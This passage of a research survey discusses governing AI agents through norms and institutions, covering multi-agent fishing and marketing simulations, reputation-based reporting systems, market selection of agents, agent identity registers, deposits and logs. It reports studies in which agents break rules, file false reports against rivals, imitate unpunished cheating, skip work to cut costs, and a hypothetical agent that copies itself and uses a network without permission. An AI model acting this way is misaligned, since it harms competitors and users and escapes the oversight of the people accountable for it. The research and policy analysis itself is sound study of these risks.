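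The experiment combined two growth rates with two kinds of starting belief. Altruistic agents were given beliefs such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents were given beliefs such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Some groups included both kinds of agent. The experiment tested seven models, with ten runs in each condition.

| | Altruistic start | Selfish start |
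|---|---|---|
| Scarce fish (r = 0.2) | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer, while smaller models collapsed early | The three larger models collapsed sooner, and smaller models again collapsed early |
| Plentiful fish (r = 0.6) | Smaller models sometimes starved because they fished too little | Smaller models often lasted longer, and DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit |

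When fish were plentiful, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting beliefs. The choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival, and starting beliefs for only 2 percent. When fish were scarce, the differences between models were much less certain, and in direct comparisons only the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was statistically significant.

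The researchers also ran the experiment with parts of the design removed. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from one another lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with a benchmark of 21. Voting without learning from others worked especially well in groups with selfish beliefs, perhaps because agents that copy the most successful fisher also copy overfishing. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other models.

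Survival is a poor measure of generosity here, because a group of very restrained agents could fail if one of them starved while the lake was still full of fish. "Altruistic" therefore means cautious about fishing.

### Agents that report one another

Enforcement is harder when agents compete, because they can use accusations to remove rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) simulated three competitive settings: agents that marketed products on social media, chatbots that competed for users, and fishing agents that shared a lake. All the agents received written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and could report violations.

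Half of the agents in each group were bad actors. Some ran on a version of the Qwen3-Next-80B model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to marketing or fishing. Others ran on the ordinary model and were prompted to win aggressively or, in the most extreme case, to misuse the reporting system.

The specially trained agents broke the norms more often and filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, although nobody had told them to. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a marketing agent benefits when any competitor is removed, while a fishing agent benefits most when the competitor removed is one that overfishes.

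They compared five ways of handling reports:

1. Naive: the system removes any agent that another agent reports.
2. Checked: a small language model examines each report, and the system removes the accused agent only if the report holds up.
3. Backfire: the system also removes anyone whose report fails the check.
4. RepVote: each agent has a reputation based on its past reports. The reputations of the agents that report someone add up, and a check takes place only when the sum reaches 2/3.
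5. EscRepVote: this works in the same way, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), so every agent starts at 2/3. After four valid and four false reports, an agent's reputation is 6/11, or about 0.55, and two such agents can still trigger a check. An agent can therefore keep its influence by mixing valid reports with false ones. EscRepVote replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f). If k is 3, the same record gives a reputation of 6/(7 + 30), or about 0.16, and triggering a check would take five such agents. After ten reports of each kind, the reputation is about 0.52 under RepVote and 0.07 under EscRepVote.

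The table shows each system's score for removing rule-breakers while sparing the rest. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| | Marketing, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, told to misuse reports | Chatbot, told to misuse reports | Fishing, told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
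| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents told to misuse reports, but it also removed honest agents that made a mistake, and it did worse than chance in one setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations that Ye and Steinhardt tested, so it is the safest choice when nobody knows what kind of bad actors to expect.

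This advantage depends on the same agents staying in the group and keeping their names. The groups were fixed and played 15 rounds, so an agent that made a false report early on could still suffer for it later. A newcomer has no record and starts at 2/3, which is high enough for a single report to trigger a check. An agent that could return under a new name after each false report would never lose influence. The reputation systems therefore suit communities that keep track of their members, and would have little effect on a stranger who appears only once.

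Stating norms seems to do little without enforcement. In a simulated market, Bojja and E (*Learning to Behave*, 2026) found that stating a norm had no real effect by itself, while stating it and sometimes enforcing it improved compliance. Agents may also imitate cheating that goes unpunished. Import AI (2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind's mathematics agents in which some honest agents began to cheat after seeing cheaters succeed.

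### What a market of agents rewards

Markets can also change a population of agents by driving some of them out of business. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran groups of 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in October 2026. The agents differed only in their prompts and answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. New agents, with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt.

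In one market, a wrong answer meant a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents came to write much less and skipped most of the working, so accuracy fell to 10 percent.

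No agent knew how the market paid, and none received feedback, so none could have decided to work less carefully. In groups where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. This change could be due to chance, but it suggests that rewriting prompts may alter behaviour even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes had no such comparison. The agents in the market experiment never dealt with one another, so it tested the quality of their work, not cooperation. But it does show that a market can make sellers less reliable if buyers pay for answers without checking them.

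Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents deal with one another. Researchers can use it to test whether fake credentials or psychological persuasion distort trade, and whether agents favour sellers based on their position in search results or the order in which their offers arrive.

Agents might also favour other AI systems. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, found that language models prefer text written by language models. This could be a form of in-group favouritism, the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found no detectable extra preference for text from the same model, so the models seem to share a preference for a certain style of writing. Either way, a human seller who writes her own offers could lose business, though she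 might avoid this by having a model rewrite them.

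## What the human cases can and cannot teach about norms for people and AI agents

People have spent thousands of years working out how to deal with strangers, while AI agents that can negotiate and buy are only a few years old. Several researchers therefore look to human institutions for ideas about how to govern agents. Their reasoning is an argument by analogy, with four premises:

1. People's present norms assume partners who are few, identifiable and punishable, and AI agents often are not.
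2. Human societies faced a similar problem when people began to deal with strangers, and met it with new institutions.
3. We know how those institutions worked.
4. The same mechanisms would work on agents, or on the people who deploy them.

If all four premises are true, institutions like those that made people fairer to strangers could also make AI agents deal fairly. But some premises are better supported than others, and the evidence for the third varies by institution. It is fairly good for clans that answer for cattle traders, but much weaker for belief in watchful gods and for medieval marriage rules.

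### Learning a society's norms instead of a list of values

Developers usually try to make an AI system behave well by training it on people's preferences or written principles. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025), an economist and law professor, argues that this approach is based on a misunderstanding of how people come to behave acceptably. Communities keep revising what they accept, through everything from campfire arguments to court rulings, so any fixed list will be incomplete and soon out of date. Hadfield argues that agents should instead have "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members approve of and punish.

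Hadfield illustrates this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its training mentioned vases. A person paid by the box walks around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she can imagine losing her pay or her reputation if she broke it.

Hadfield's history of institutions supports the second premise. Small groups could decide what was acceptable by discussing it. As groups grew and their members became more specialized and varied, they needed elders, and later courts, to settle disagreements. Garfield and colleagues' survey of punishment loosely fits this account. In it, specialization predicted punishment on behalf of the community better than population size did, though that estimate was uncertain.

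An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute develops the idea using a theory by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In this theory, a stable community needs an institution that labels behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and members who punish the unacceptable behaviour. The theory assumes only that members pursue their own goals and avoid punishment, so in principle it could apply to software. The essay also distinguishes competence, the ability to predict and avoid penalties, from compliance, which means keeping the rules even when an agent could escape a penalty. An agent that was only competent would cheat whenever nobody could detect it.

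The essay imagines an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A supplier who has been delivering late offers to pay into the agent's own crypto wallet in return for a new contract. In another case, a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Instructions about price and quality would not settle either case. The essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", in which panels of citizens or experts, chosen by democratic procedures, would write standards and judge examples. Agents could also consult these institutions about hard cases.

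The essay also proposes that agents refuse to deal with firms that break the law. Suppose half of a supplier's customers would leave if he ignored a court order. If agents that look only at price replace those customers, he can ignore the court without losing any customers. But agents can also punish wrongly, as Ye and Steinhardt found when some of their agents filed false reports against competitors.

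In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that societies hold together without agreeing on values, because they have ways to settle conflicts. Norms backed by approval and disapproval govern how people treat strangers, whereas friends adapt their behaviour to their shared history. But norms can stabilize bad behaviour as well as good. An agent that had learned the norms of an eighteenth-century slave port would have kept its contracts and helped to sell people. Leibo and colleagues also warn that machines' norms may drift away from human values if machines learn mostly from one another and people cannot sanction them.

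A member of Hadfield's audience also worried that institutions may become less responsive to the public if agents take over the work of running them, since the people who do that work now can refuse to carry out orders. Hadfield replied that agents can follow our institutions without sitting on juries or voting, but agreed that corporations, which are also artificial legal persons, have gained political power that society has failed to control. The reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because an agent that processes benefit claims could affect how an institution works without having a vote.

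### Partners who can copy themselves

The first premise is partly wrong, because city dwellers already deal with many people they couldn't identify, and many agents are easy to trace. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that banks have to verify their customers, so an agent's actions at a bank can already be attributed to its user. Such an agent is easier to trace than a person who pays cash.

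Tracing is harder when agents deal directly with one another. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an agent speed up her home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI officers tell her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent decided to use the network, or on whose behalf.

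Copying also makes punishment easier to escape. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, write that human accountability relies on "identity friction", the difficulty of changing one's body or relationships to avoid a penalty. An agent might copy itself and get new credentials. People already do something similar with "phoenix companies", when they close a firm to escape its debts and open another. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Because agents make an old trick easier, the existing remedies for it are a reasonable place to start.

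### Registers, deposits and legal persons

Roads need traffic lights and number plates as well as trained drivers. Chan and colleagues argue that trained agents will likewise need external systems, which they call "agent infrastructure". One part is identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private until someone had a legal reason to ask for it, though even this could discourage whistleblowers. Other parts include certificates about how an agent works, identifiers for each running copy, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

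The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of an online course, describes how central and informal enforcement could work together. A government might issue identifiers, and agents could then avoid partners who had none or had a bad record. The course also cautions that designing rules from above requires someone who controls the setting, and that they may not want to promote cooperation.

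Proposals differ on how much registration is necessary. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent whose ownership is unclear cannot register, and one that becomes detached from its owner loses its authority when its credential expires. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing agents without a universal register. An investigator puts a distinctive marker, or "canary", into material that the agent reads, and the company supplying the AI searches its records for the marker. This seems less useful against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, since no company would have the records. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm by agents is less mature than other kinds.

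Finding a responsible person may not be enough. Arbel and colleagues argue that owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do, so the law should also give agents something to lose. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could hold money, make contracts and face lawsuits. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid fines and keep out agents that might waste its funds. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt and those with coherent goals to survive.

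Bankruptcy improves agents' behavior less reliably than this suggests. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, it made agents more accurate when they paid for mistakes, but much less accurate when they paid only for the length of their answers. A-corps would likewise come to obey the law only if breaking it usually lost them money.

Leibo and colleagues find older precedents for sanctioning AI agents. If a ship causes damage and its distant owner ignores the lawsuit, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Medieval courts could declare someone an outlaw, which let anyone punish him. Similarly, an AI agent might lose its registration, and other agents that kept dealing with it would risk penalties too.

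Others would keep responsibility with people. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who says the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when machines cause harm. They also cite Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because such businesses would mostly be useful for crime. Hadfield thinks the choice is open but suspects that agents will become legal persons for the same reason companies did, which is that suing a company is easier than tracking down its managers and owners.

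The fourth premise is much safer to assume for people than for agents. A seller who expects a fine whenever his agent lies has a reason to instruct it carefully, however the agent works internally. The penalty deters the agent itself only if the agent has fairly stable goals, the penalty sets those goals back, and the agent takes this into account.

### An agent buys a laptop from a stranger

The comparisons with ships and outlaws come from Leibo and colleagues. The comparisons below with Ethiopian clans, watching gods and loose kinship are more speculative. They extend evidence about people to software, and they appear in neither the proposals above nor the studies of people.

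Suppose a café owner's agent wants to buy a refurbished laptop, and an unknown seller's agent offers one. The seller knows the battery is failing, but the buyer won't find out for a month. Hiding the fault earns the seller an extra $200.

Suppose a seller who cares only about money can gain $200 by cheating. He will cheat unless the penalty, multiplied by the chance that someone traces the fraud to him, is more than $200. If that chance is 5 percent, the penalty must be above $4,000. If a register raises the chance to 80 percent, a penalty just above $250 is enough. But if the only penalty is losing an account he can replace for $1, he will cheat even if he is certain to be caught.

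Arsi cattle traders solve a similar problem by holding a seller's clan responsible for him, and he can't replace his clan as easily as he could replace an online account. For an AI agent, the responsible party might be the developer that trained the model, the deployer that runs the agent as a service, or the owner for whom it acts.

The owner is more like the cattle seller than the clan, because he knows about the fault and keeps the money. A buyer may not need a clan unless he can't find the owner, in which case he needs someone else to hold responsible. If the owner told his agent only to get the best price, he might argue that he didn't foresee the lie. Leibo and colleagues warn that courts may accept this defence.

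The developer is easier to find, since only a few companies train the leading models, and it can retrain a model that often lies. But boycotting the developer would punish too many people. If a fifth of sellers use agents built on the same model, a buyer who avoids that model gives up all of those sellers because of one bad laptop. The developer also can't inspect the battery, and if the seller runs a downloaded copy of the model, the developer can't retrain or withdraw that copy.

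The deployer fits best because it can check who the seller is, hold back his payment for a month and close his account. If marketplaces turned away deployers whose customers often cheated, each deployer would have a reason to keep cheats out. But it would earn fees from the sellers it was supposed to police. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A deployer's approval could become equally worthless unless the deployer had to pay when its customers cheated.

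Leibo and colleagues suggest a deposit modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. The owner was liable for the slave's debts only up to the value of the fund. In the laptop example, the size of the deposit has to depend on how fast the agent can sell. A herder can sell only the animals he brings to market, but an agent that sells 100 bad laptops a day will have sold 3,000 in the month before the first complaint and made an extra $600,000. A single deposit of $250 would not deter that. If each fraud has an 80 percent chance of being traced, the deployer would have to keep a little over $250 on deposit for every laptop sold in the past month, or about $750,000 in total. An alternative is to limit how many laptops a new seller may sell.

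Buyers can cheat too, for example by claiming that a good battery has failed. Han and colleagues warn that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting those systems may become normal. A seller's agent that always gave refunds would invite false claims, so the deployer would sometimes need to have a person inspect the laptop.

An Arsi clan is a single group that outsiders can identify and boycott, and that can discipline its members. With AI agents, these roles are split among several companies, which can blame one another. The deployer could refund the café owner first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The café owner would then need to find only one company, as a cattle buyer needs to know only one clan.

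### Logs in place of a watching god

A complete log of an agent's messages would do only part of what believers expect of a watching god. It would preserve the lie about the battery, but someone would have to read the log. If an auditor checked one conversation in 1,000 against the laptop, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to deter a $200 fraud. Software could read every conversation, but it would see only what the agent wrote about the battery, not the battery's condition.

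Belief in a god can affect people's behaviour whether or not the god exists. Developers might try to copy this by telling agents that someone always checks their work. But an agent that discovered this was false would lose that reason to behave well and have grounds to doubt its other instructions.

Training agents to value honesty for its own sake would be more like how people internalize norms. People acquire such values over years and rarely give them up on request. Leibo and colleagues observed in 2024 that language models would often drop their values when asked. Where this is still true, the values may last only until the seller rewrites his agent's instructions, so the deployer would need to control some of those instructions itself.

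The research on religion doesn't show which of these methods would work best, but it does suggest a risk. The clearest link between belief and fairness was in how people treated others of the same faith. If agents developed a similar pattern, they might be honest with customers of their own platform and less honest with everyone else.

### Agents with clans and agents without them

Hamilton's rule about helping relatives gives no reason to expect two copies of the same model to help each other, even though they are more alike than identical twins. This is because companies don't usually choose which model to copy by how much its copies have helped each other.

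Favouritism is more likely to come from ownership. Han and colleagues point out that agents may act together because they belong to the same company or serve the same interest group. A shopping agent that sent its users only to its developer's shop would resemble a villager who buys only from cousins. The history of the Church's marriage rules suggests that one remedy is to stop groups from closing themselves off. A regulator could require a marketplace to admit other companies' agents on equal terms.

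This would not be enough on its own, just as loose kin ties alone did not make the Hadza generous to strangers. An open marketplace would also need a way to deal with cheats. A firm that lets agents replace its long-standing suppliers could lose partners who would have helped it through a shortage, much as some medieval widows lost the support of their husbands' relatives.

Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to organize accountability. In the "individualist" design, each agent has a permanent identity and answers for its own conduct. In the "relational" design, an agent needs a supervisor and a place in an organization before it can trade. The supervisor and the organization may both suffer if the agent does harm, and any new agents it creates inherit its reputation. Leibo and colleagues link the first design to liberal individualism and the second to Confucian ethics. The relational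 design resembles the Chinese clans that Greif and Tabellini studied, and the individualist design resembles the courts of European cities.

The relational design makes it harder for a cheat to start again under a new name, because someone has to vouch for the new agent. It also makes it harder for honest newcomers to start trading if nobody knows them. A marketplace could reduce this problem by letting newcomers trade in small amounts until they have a record.

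### Why the past is an uneven guide

Successful institutions leave more records than failed ones. Suppose 100 societies tried holding groups responsible for their members' actions, and it worked in 20 of them. If records survive from 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, historians will find 16 successes and 8 failures. The method will seem to have worked in two-thirds of cases rather than a fifth. Studies of existing societies, such as Rustagi's study of the Arsi, avoid some of this problem but cannot show how many similar arrangements collapsed elsewhere.

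Many of these institutions were also coercive or arose by accident. The Arsi livestock markets grew out of an army's conquest, and the *peculium* was part of slavery. The Church did not set out to make Europeans more individualistic. We may learn from how an institution worked without wanting to repeat how it arose, but if it arose by accident, its history doesn't show us how to build one on purpose. Making a group answer for its members is also unfair to the honest ones, who suffer for what a cheat does.

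Human institutions had time to adjust. The Church took centuries to extend its marriage rules, while companies replace AI models within months. If a regulator takes two years to respond to complaints about an agent, several newer versions with different faults may already have replaced it. Retraining can correct a fault in many copies at once, which no clan could do with its members, but it can also give every copy the same new fault.

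Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Han and colleagues stress that an AI system may act like a person without reasoning as a person does. A human trader and an AI agent might both admit that a battery is failing, the trader because he would be ashamed to lie and the agent because its training data contains many honest advertisements. A new sales script might then change the agent's behaviour but not the trader's. Evidence that shame or reputation keeps people honest therefore doesn't show that either will keep agents honest.

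Randomized experiments on norms are much easier to run with AI agents than with human societies. Nobody could assign clans or gods to societies at random, but researchers can run many copies of the same group of agents, give half of the copies a deposit rule or a reporting system, and compare the results. These experiments would leave out the sellers who write the agents' instructions, so some trials would need real people with their own money at stake.
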